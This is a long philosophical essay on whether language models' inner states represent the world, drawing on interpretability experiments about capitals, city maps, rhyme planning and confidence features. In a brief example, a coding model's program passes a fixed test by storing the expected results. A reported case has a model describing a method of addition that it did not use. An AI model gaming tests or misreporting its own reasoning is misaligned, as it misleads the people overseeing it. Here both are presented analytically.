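Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a relation that models learn from ordinary text. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which word ranked highest at each stage. "Poland" ranked highest until layer 19, where a feed-forward layer (a part of the network that processes each token separately) added a vector, and "Warsaw" then ranked highest instead.

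The researchers then gave the model text that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, and replaced the output of the feed-forward layers from layer 18 onwards with this vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the countries they tested, the right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model had only weak associations for countries that people rarely write about. For the capitals of US states, it failed in about 20% of cases. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a related result for the larger model GPT-J, which continued sentences about visiting Mongolia or Belarus with the right capital after researchers added a single vector.

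If the same step leads from many countries to their capitals, that step is a relation between points in activation space, and the model's output depends on it. Williams treats this as suggestive evidence of causal sensitivity. He speculates that the model might calculate the step from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to "Poland". Attention could bring the vectors together, and a feed-forward layer could compare them.

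Merullo and colleagues didn't show that the model makes this comparison. The vector might instead work as an instruction to name the capital, with the model's activity for each country already containing the capital's name. The researchers also found no sign of this mechanism for relations in which several things share one answer.

Even if Williams's speculation is right, the experiment can't show whether the relation matches geography or text, because Poland is paired with Warsaw both on the map and in what people write.

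### Pushing cities around the globe

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing whether success depends on a match with the world. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of two language models. In one, GPT-Neo, they adjusted the activity for a city's name to move the probe's reading closer to or farther from the city's true location. They then had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in.

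Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 adjustments towards the true location, but fell to nearly zero after 80 adjustments away from it. The model's score for the right country, before conversion into a probability, rose by an average of 0.0118 in the first case and fell by an average of 9.25 in the second. If the other words' scores stayed the same, a fall of 9.25 would divide the odds of the right answer by about 10,000.

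Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates hardly helped. That may be true, but the two edits also differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and a penalty on squared error, each adjustment changes the error by a fixed proportion. Suppose the proportion is 10% and the probe initially places a city 500 kilometres from its true location. Eighty adjustments towards the true location leave an error of about 100 metres, while 80 adjustments away from it produce an error of about a million kilometres. No city's name would produce such activity, and the model might fail to answer any question about the city, not just geographical ones.

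Another experiment guards against this problem better. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer, and found that random noise in an earlier layer didn't affect its accuracy. When they moved the activity for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. The scores moved in the right direction, but not enough to change the classifier's answer. The intervention also affected a classifier that the researchers had added, not the model's own choice of words.

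A model could pass both experiments without a map if it only sorted cities into countries, because moving Tokyo towards Argentina would make it look less Japanese. A better test would be to ask which of two cities in the same country is closer to a third, which a model couldn't work out from a list of countries. Williams adds that Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real locations, so we don't know whether changing the match with patterns in text would have had a larger effect.

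### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, edited the arrangement of a whole set of concepts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's layer 28 activity for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week and the months each formed a loop, while letters and ages formed open curves.

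The researchers moved the model's activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. To see why the path matters, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. The point halfway along the straight line is near the centre, 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.2 from Saturday, so it is not particularly close to any day.

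The model's outputs fitted this picture. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those that the model produces without any editing. For two probability distributions p and q, their distance is

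−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero if the distributions are identical. They added up the distance to the nearest natural output along each path.

| Answers | Along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activity that would produce it. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though less closely for ages than for the other three. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that straight-line edits push a model's predictions off target, while edits along the curve keep them closer to it.

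This is the strongest evidence so far that the arrangement of states in a language model affects what it does. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the answer is largely settled. The loop may determine which answers count as near alternatives without helping the model work out that Friday comes four days after Monday. To test whether it does help, someone could move the activity for "Monday" one seventh of the way round the loop in an early layer and see whether the answer changes from Friday to Saturday.

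We also can't tell from the days of the week whether the model exploits a match with the world or with text. Karkada and colleagues showed that months form a circle because of how often words occur together, and the same is probably true of days. Wurgaft and colleagues also used arrangements that ordinary text couldn't have supplied. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted a model with the words from a long random walk through it. Moving the model's activity along one dimension of the fitted surface then changed the predicted row or column without much affecting the other. But the model had learned this arrangement from the prompt, so it still came from patterns in a sequence of words.

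### Canberra or Sydney?

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits the match between the arrangement of its inner states and the world, or the match between that arrangement and the statistics of text. Researchers would adjust the arrangement to improve each match separately and see which change improved performance more. If they weakened each match instead, weakening the one the model exploits should harm performance more.

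This test works only where the world and the text differ. France is no use if Paris is both its capital and the city that people most often mention with it. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney". He gives Nigeria as another likely case, since its capital is Abuja but "Nigeria" may occur more often with "Lagos".

Suppose that when people write "The capital of Australia is", the next word is "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once. One edit moves the model's pairings of countries and cities closer to the real capitals, and the other moves them closer to the most frequent companions. The penalty is the negative logarithm used in training. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

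| Edit | Canberra | Sydney | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Closer to capitals | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Closer to frequent companions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The match with the capitals helps here, even though we have measured success only by how well the model predicts text. Williams points out that a text predictor could use accurate geography even to imitate someone who knows little geography, by starting from the right answer and then changing it.

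Testing the edit on one sentence wouldn't be enough, though, because almost any edit that pushes a late layer towards "Canberra" will make that word more likely, whatever the layer normally does. Williams therefore wants to measure success across the whole range of relevant contexts. Some should need the capital without naming it, such as a question about when the capital of Australia was founded. Others should favour Sydney, such as a sentence about where most tourists land.

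The earlier experiments suggest further precautions. If a model is already near its best, tightening either match will hardly improve its performance, so researchers will learn more from loosening them. They would have to loosen both by the same amount and keep the model's activity within its natural range, or they might only measure general damage to the model. They would also need a good description of the structure in the text, perhaps from the co-occurrence counts that Karkada and colleagues used.

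Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest is in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024), which cites earlier findings that models sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words often occur together. Zhang, Li and Wu invented countries and their capitals, made each capital famous for a real animal such as the lion, and trained existing models on these facts. Some models received plain statements, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. Others received passages that gave each of several cities a colour and then identified the capital only by its colour. In these passages, the country occurred with the right city no more often than with the wrong ones.

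Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B answered direct questions perfectly. When a question combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the model trained on plain statements was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the other. The models trained on plain statements were about as likely to name Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". Zhang and colleagues undid the new training layer by layer and found that these models' direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while the knowledge that supported reasoning was in the lowest third.

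Interventions let researchers separate a mere association between words from a relation that a model can reason with, though both came from text. But Andoria doesn't exist, so the relation in that example doesn't match anything in the world.

Two other studies distinguish models' predictions from simple statistics without editing the models' activity. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examined how much tokens describing a scene help a model predict the matching words in speech to children. Early in training, the benefit followed how often the tokens and words occurred together, but it later diverged from those counts.

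*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) used random walks on a grid, each ending at a set point after 20 steps. Predicting the next step requires less information than the walker's position and the time left provide. In one version, obstacles gave three different squares identical next-step probabilities. Transformers nevertheless encoded position and time at an early stage, in nearly the same way in every version, and later converted them into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without a separate stage like this, so the need to predict isn't enough to produce one.

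### What the edited states are about

Editing a state can show that it affects the output, and a good set of edits can show that relations among states affect it too. Showing what the states are about takes a further argument, even for Othello. The moves so far determine the board, so the network's states might be summaries of lists of moves and not be about a board. The unreachable boards count against the simplest version of this idea, since no list of legal moves leads to them. But each square's state could still summarize the moves that affected that square, and the network could combine 64 such summaries in a new way.

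Williams stresses in the published abstract that we must carefully eliminate these more modest interpretations. His proposed experiment would eliminate one of them. If a closer match with the capitals helped a model, but a closer match with the words that often occur together didn't, co-occurrence counts would no longer explain its success. By Shea's standard, that would be good evidence that the model's states are about countries and their capitals.

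The Sydney example wouldn't rule out a subtler interpretation, that the model's states match what people write when they name a country's capital. Most people who name Australia's capital write "Canberra", so the example can't distinguish this from a match with the real capital. Researchers would need a case in which most writers are wrong, like the guidebooks that put Colby next to Aston. In such a case, an edit that made the model's answers truer would make its predictions of text worse. Researchers could measure both effects exactly and still disagree about whether the edit had helped, unless they had a reason to judge the model's success by either the truth of its answers or the accuracy of its predictions.

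## Training history and what counts as success for a text predictor

If nearly every guidebook puts Colby next to Aston, we can't tell whether a more accurate map helps a model until we know what the model is supposed to do. Williams follows Shea, who looks at how a behaviour came to persist. On Shea's view, an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way.

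Shea describes three processes that can do this: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Finding food can involve all three. Animals disposed to find food leave more descendants, animals that find food survive to look for more, and animals tend to repeat movements that brought them food.

A frog snaps at little black things that fly past. Most of them have been flies, and frogs survived because they ate flies, not because they caught things that were small and black. So the frog succeeds when it catches a fly, or at least something nutritious, and fails when it catches a drifting seed, although it responds to both in the same way. (Pain and Mann's account of signals relies on a similar history.)

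### Likely answers and true answers

For a language model, the relevant history is its training. In the main phase, adjustments raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next in the training text, even if that token completes a falsehood. True continuations are often likely, much as little black flying things are often flies, but Williams argues that only likelihood drives the adjustments. He concludes that a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text.

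In fine-tuning on human judgements, reviewers choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, perhaps under instructions to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores then guide further training of the language model. Because reviewers can now reject an answer for being false, Williams thinks a model trained this way can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

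He illustrates the difference with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and nobody retrains the model. When someone asks for the capital, the model still outputs "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

Suppose that 95% of writers continue to put "Warsaw" and the rest put "Kraków". With the penalty used in training, two possible models would compare as follows (the numbers are invented):

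| Probabilities the model gives | Average penalty for predicting text | Chance of naming the real capital |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw 0.95, Kraków 0.05 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Warsaw 0.05, Kraków 0.95 | 2.85 | 95% |

An experimenter has to choose a measure of success that suits the model's training. Chen and colleagues changed where their two models represented cities on the globe, then checked whether the models named the right country. Williams says they should have measured how probable the answers were as text, because neither model had been trained on human feedback.

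One could object that he stops too early in the chain of causes. Writers put "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital, so that fact also helped shape the weights. But a novel in which Gdańsk is the capital would shape them in the same way, even though Gdańsk isn't the capital. The frog's history is different because a seed that resembles a fly doesn't feed a frog.

### World structure as a means of prediction

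We can't tell how a model performs a task just by knowing what the task is. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens. A pure predictor might predict what people will write about Poland using an internal structure that matches the real capitals, or it might rely directly on which words tend to occur together. In the first case, the match would help explain the model's success, even though success would consist only in predicting text.

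Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a reason to expect the first case, at least sometimes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026), they argue that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They think text can supply the information because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. On the second requirement, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

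They argue from efficiency that prediction alone can produce such functions. There are far more ways to describe the world in words than states of the world to describe, so a network can save capacity by tracking the states. Suppose a body of text mentions the straight-line distances between 1,000 towns. A network could store all 499,500 distances, or it could store 2,000 coordinates and calculate any distance from them. Training should then favour inner states that track where the towns are.

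Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. They admit that a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, whereas ordinary text doesn't, and in a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* they call this part of their case more tentative. Their caution seems right, because the argument shows that tracking the world can save capacity, not that training will find this solution. The planetary network, for example, predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of force behind them.

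*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) also points out that data can be compressed in many ways. It distinguishes instrumental knowledge, which a system has if it can perform a wide range of tasks, from worldly knowledge, which requires using a model that preserves the structure of real things and processes. When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. The change of words shouldn't affect a system that worked out the forces. Two prompts to a long-outdated model provide little evidence about current models, but they show how someone could tell the two kinds of knowledge apart.

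A model of the forces also takes a lot of computation. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect a trade-off, in which a language model learns only as much about the world as helps with its common training tasks. Predicting whether water will run left or right, for example, takes a coarser model than tracing its exact path. If they are right, a pure predictor could rely on world structure for some subjects and on word patterns for others. Researchers would have to test each subject separately, and Williams's proposed test with capitals is still the most direct way to do so.

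### Do raters reward truth?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on fine-tuning. They imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by factual accuracy, and an algorithm that makes the preferred answers more probable. Inner states that carry information about Poland, for example, then persist because they help the model say true things about it. Carrying that information becomes their function, and they misrepresent Poland when they fail to perform it. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

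The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, when models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's abilities and its content are separate matters, since simple organisms can have states with content and a very capable system could lack them.

That answer is consistent, but it has an unwelcome consequence, which they accept. Two networks could have exactly the same weights even if one had both kinds of training and the other reached those weights through prediction alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. On their account, some states would be about the world in the first network but not in the second, although both networks would produce the same answers through the same internal processes. The example of the voles on Stoat Island and Quoll Island raised the same worry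 about content that depends on history.

A more practical difficulty is that real raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The comparison with the frog fails here because a falsehood that looks true to the rater earns as much reward as a truth, whereas the frog gets no food from a seed that looks like a fly.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model just after Poland moves its capital, and reviewers have to choose between "Warsaw" and "Kraków". Only 10% of them have heard the news, so "Kraków" wins one comparison in ten. Reward models commonly assume that the odds of reviewers preferring answer A to answer B are

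exp(score of A − score of B).

Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "Warsaw" correspond to a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Human feedback would then push the model towards the same false answer as prediction does. If the developers asked reviewers to consult an official source, and 95% then chose the correct answer, "Kraków", it would score higher than "Warsaw" by ln 19, or about 2.9.

Human feedback therefore makes truth part of the standard only to the extent that raters know or check the facts. When raters share a mistake, the training record fits the task of saying what they believe better than the task of saying what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate in their example that the judges rank answers by accuracy, so the example doesn't address the empirical question of how often raters share mistakes.

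They could reply that the developers wanted true answers, whatever the raters believed. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions, as they do for a fuel gauge. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* aims to show that a model's states can be about the world without people giving them that meaning, and appealing to what the developers wanted would weaken this claim. Wojciech Kryszak raises a related doubt in a comment on the blog post about the paper. An industrial controller's inner states also help it succeed because people adjusted it until it did, and it isn't obvious why a language model should be different. Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the problem remains unsolved.

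### Whether producing text is action

Gładziejewski holds that a representation must guide a system's actions. Yildirim and Paul likewise hold, in the 2024 version of their paper, which Williams quotes, that a world model must support "accurate planning and high-reward actions back in the real world". A system that only produces text does not seem to plan or act in this way.

During the main phase of training, a text predictor's output doesn't affect its next input. The next token comes from the training text whatever the network predicted, so the network can't act to get more information, as a person might walk round a bush to look for a tiger. When a trained model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but the output affects only the model itself until someone reads it. A user who asked for directions may then reply that they were wrong, or drive somewhere because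 of them. In training on feedback, the model's answers also affect how its weights change.

According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. They think many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard, particularly those fine-tuned on human preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set a stricter standard, requiring outputs stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. However, they are asking whether chatbots have beliefs and desires, and a map can guide action in a much simpler system.

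A clerk who answers telephone enquiries about distances by looking at a map is clearly using the map, even though she never goes anywhere. The better the map matches the roads, the more often she is right. Her answers are actions that the map guides. A language model's answers could count as actions in the same way, provided that they can succeed or fail and that their success depends on how well an inner structure matches its target. The interventions on language models show that inner structure can affect the output, which is part of what this requires.

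To stay alive, Gładziejewski's creature moves so that its input comes to match its prediction. The clerk example doesn't show that a text predictor does this. A pure predictor adjusts its predictions to fit a text it can't influence, and a bad prediction doesn't endanger it. So a text predictor could use an inner map without engaging in active inference.

### Systems that are not confined to text

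Besides processing text, many current systems take images as input, search the web, run programs and, in some cases, control robots. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, adding images isn't enough to give a model's states content about the world. The model CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gave CLIP's states any function beyond matching, since it didn't reward them for tracking the things in the pictures.

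In their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic about robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on movements as well as images and language. They argue that some internal states in such a system persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. If the robot reaches for a cup where people usually write that cups are kept, and the cup is somewhere else, it will miss. Matching the text more closely would not help, so the robot's success is a reason to think these states represent the cup rather than patterns in writing.

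Training on tasks with outcomes that can be checked can also reduce dependence on raters' opinions. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of numbers, a computer runs it, and the model gets a reward if the result is in order. A program that only looks right gets no reward. But the reward still depends on the test. If the test always uses the same three lists, a program that just stores the three correct results will also pass, and training will reinforce it equally.

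Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that a general agent must have learned a model of its environment, but a coding agent's environment consists of files and programs, not Polish cities. Success at running code gives the agent's states a standard beyond likely text, but only for things that affect whether the code runs. So this training needn't make the agent's point for Burley represent the town.

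Williams's worry that a model never deals with anything except text therefore applies only to models confined to text. The claim that success is just likelihood applies more narrowly, to models trained only to predict. But a robot or a coding agent must also exploit a resemblance in order to represent anything with it, and tools make it harder to say which structure the system exploits. If an agent looks up every distance on an online map, its answers are right because the online map matches the roads. Its own three points for Aston, Burley and Colby might match the roads equally well but contribute nothing to those answers.

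## Detached use and error detection in text predictors

A model's answers can count as actions guided by an inner map, as the telephone clerk's answers can. Gładziejewski also requires that the system be able to use the map while detached from its target, and to detect errors in the map. A text-trained model has no direct contact with Aston or Burley, so it seems to meet the first requirement automatically. But the same lack of contact makes it hard to see how the model could detect its errors about them.

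### What detachment was meant to show

Gładziejewski required detachment partly to exclude things like Tonneau's key, which works only in its lock. The condition is informative for a rat because the rat is sometimes at the gate and sometimes away from it. If its gate cells fire in sequence with others while it rests elsewhere, the gate isn't driving them. We can't make this comparison for a text-trained model's states about coconuts, because no coconut is ever present to drive them.

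Suppose a network contains a unit that fires at the word "coconut" and makes "palm" more likely to follow. The unit works without any coconuts present, but it responds to the word as the frog's cell responds to a bug. It is therefore detached only if its target is the fruit rather than the word, and the target is what we were trying to find out. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, which separates words from the things they refer to. This habit of writers, rather than anything the network does, separates the unit from coconuts.

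Lack of contact with a target doesn't rule out representing it. An atlas is still an atlas even if its readers never travel. But a target's absence alone is not evidence that a model uses its internal states to stand for that target, as a traveller uses points on a map to stand for towns. Better evidence would be a state that guides the model's output when the prompt doesn't mention what the state stands for, or a series of states that runs through steps the model hasn't yet written.

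### States that the prompt does not mention

A transformer computes all its states from the prompt, so no state is completely independent of it. But we can look for partial detachment, like that of the driver with the satellite navigator, by testing whether a model's output follows an inner state when that state conflicts with the prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second, more interpretable network to imitate parts of the model and traced how its "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts, influenced each other. They then changed the corresponding activity in the original model. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful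 cases.

In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the later steps followed the changed internal state and the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still said "Dallas". The unedited model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

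Another case looks more like a generative model. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't name it. These activated features for its other symptoms, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for those symptoms weakened and the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gall bladder or bile ducts.

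An illness is a hidden cause and its symptoms are effects, so this is roughly the pattern Gładziejewski describes. But it is a single textbook case, and medical writing often mentions pre-eclampsia and its symptoms together. The researchers also suppressed the state for the cause. Weakening the link between the cause and one symptom would have better tested whether the model relies on that relation.

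### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence that a language model prepares for words it hasn't yet written comes from the same study. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and chose different words to lead up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

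With these features, we can check whether the model uses a representation both when the thing it represents is present and when it is absent, which we couldn't do with coconuts. The "green" feature is active when the word "green" is in the text, and it can also guide the model before the word appears. But the thing represented here is a word. "Rabbit" suits the couplet because it rhymes with "grab it", which is a fact about the word rather than the animal. The word also has to make sense after a line about a carrot, so the plan may draw on what the model has learned about rabbits, but the experiment doesn't separate facts about rabbits from facts about how people write about them.

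Not all models plan in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break in the larger models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although the probes could read the rhyme at the line break in these models too. Both relied throughout on the last word of the first line rather than on the rhyme information at the line break.

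*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the carrot line on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected its output only just before it wrote the word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was preparing to specify that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature responsible, it closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

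Being able to predict a later word from a model's activity is weak evidence of planning. The output of a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable, but the program has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) therefore require that an inner state cause the later word and also shape the words before it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing that model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

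In another of their tasks, there were five dogs, then four left, and the model had to choose between "there is" and "there are". The right verb depends on how many dogs remain, so the model has to prepare the answer "1" before writing the verb. This is closer to keeping track of a situation than finding a rhyme is. Still, the same subtraction would work for pencils, as it would in Egan's cash register.

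None of this amounts to simulating a journey, because a planned rhyme only marks the destination, whereas replay in a rat's hippocampus runs through the places on the way. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger Qwen-3 models switch to a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better. The researchers suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan, because the training text supplies the right "an" even when the model would have chosen "a". Training a model on its own outputs might change this. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) adds the missing steps by training a model to run its hidden states several steps ahead before it chooses a word, which improves its performance on puzzles such as Sudoku. The improvement shows that looking ahead helps, but not that the hidden states match the grid.

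### What the training penalty corrects

The penalty for giving a low probability to the next token is the closest thing in a text predictor to the brain's prediction error. Suppose a model's inner map puts Colby 12 kilometres from Aston, and a training text gives the true distance of 30 kilometres. The penalty is large, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. But the penalty would be just as large if the map were right and the writer had made a mistake, or if the sentence came from a novel, so its size doesn't show whether the map is wrong. Gładziejewski's traveller has a similar problem when she reaches an unexpected wall.

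With more texts, the two cases can be distinguished, provided that most writers are right, because a wrong map keeps producing large penalties while a single writer's mistake produces only one. If nearly all the writers copied the same faulty guidebook, training would change an accurate map to match the guidebook's mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a stronger conclusion from the history of training. It argues that when a model is trained only to predict text, its states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. On that view, a model that has learned the guidebook's mistake isn't wrong about anything its states represent.

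A small penalty doesn't show that a model has found the right structure either. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, and often suddenly, it starts to do well on new examples too, while its internal workings become simpler. Its error on the training examples was already low before this improvement, so no one could have learned from that error what was missing.

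After training, the weights stay fixed and the penalty has no effect. When the model writes, there is no correct next token to compare with its prediction. If it gives "12" a probability of 0.95, the penalty for writing "12" would be about 0.05 whether Colby is 12 kilometres away or 30.

### Confidence and familiarity

A fixed model can still carry information about how likely it is to be wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions were good, but less reliable on new kinds of question.

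Calibration helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but it describes a whole set of answers. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.9, about ten will be wrong. Those ten have the same probability as the rest, so people can't tell from it whether the answer about Colby's location is one of them.

A model's uncertainty may also be about wording rather than the world. Suppose a model is predicting a distance in a text. If it gives "12" and "twelve" a probability of 0.5 each, it is uncertain only about how the writer will express the distance. If it gives "12" and "30" a probability of 0.5 each, it is uncertain about the distance itself. The spread of probabilities over tokens is the same in both cases, so the model or an experimenter has to group tokens with the same meaning before using the spread as a sign that the model's map may be wrong.

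Lindsey and colleagues traced one such signal to its source. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't recognize the name and declined to answer. Features that lead to such refusals seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them. When the researchers activated these "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

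The signal can also go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of its "known answer" features were active, apparently because it recognized his name. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The features therefore responded to whether the name was familiar, not to whether the model knew the answer. A town that appears in hundreds of faulty guidebooks would also be familiar, so the features could be active even if what the model had learned about the town was wrong.

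Asking the model how it reached an answer may not reveal the method it used. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process. A model's statement that it has checked its answer is similarly weak evidence that it did.

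Some checks can expose a wrong map without new input by finding contradictions in it. Suppose that a model gives the straight-line distances as 10 kilometres from Aston to Burley, 25 from Burley to Colby and 12 from Aston to Colby. These distances are impossible together, because the route from Burley to Colby through Aston would be 22 kilometres, shorter than the direct line. A model that compared its three answers could work out that at least one was wrong, but not which. If the guidebooks had put Colby 20 kilometres from Aston, however, the three distances would be consistent, and the comparison would reveal no error even if the map were false.

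### Answers from outside

A model that can use tools gets input that doesn't depend only on its own predictions or on old text. For example, if a computer runs the model's sorting program and reports that the list is in the wrong order, the model can write another program.

A tool can correct a map of the towns only if its result depends on where the towns are. If the model looks up Colby on a website that copied the faulty guidebook, the result will confirm its mistake. If it sends a delivery robot to Colby by a straight road, the robot may report a journey of 30 kilometres instead of the expected 12. The model receives this report as text, but the text would have been different if Colby had been somewhere else. The conflict doesn't show whether the map or the robot's distance meter is wrong, though a second robot would help with that.

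The model can use the reported distance for the rest of the task because the report is now part of its input. But its weights don't change, so without the report it will start from 12 kilometres again the next day. In Gładziejewski's terms, the model has revised its hypothesis on this occasion but kept its generative model. For the correction to carry over to later tasks, developers would have to train the model on the result or give it a memory that it consults in those tasks.

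### Whether a brain does better

Like the training penalty, a brain's prediction error measures how unlikely the input was, not whether the map is wrong. It can be as low as possible even when the map is wrong, as it was for the listener at the pasture.

The brain's advantage is that it can look for evidence. Someone who believes the guidebook and walks from Aston towards Colby will end up in a field after 12 kilometres, whatever anyone has written. She can keep walking, try another road or ask a farmer, and what she learns can change the map she uses next time. A pure text predictor can't seek evidence this way, but a model with tools, a memory and further training could to some degree.

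Most people have never been to Colby, though. If all they know about it comes from the same guidebooks, their brains will minimize prediction error very well as they read, but the town will stay in the wrong place on their mental maps.
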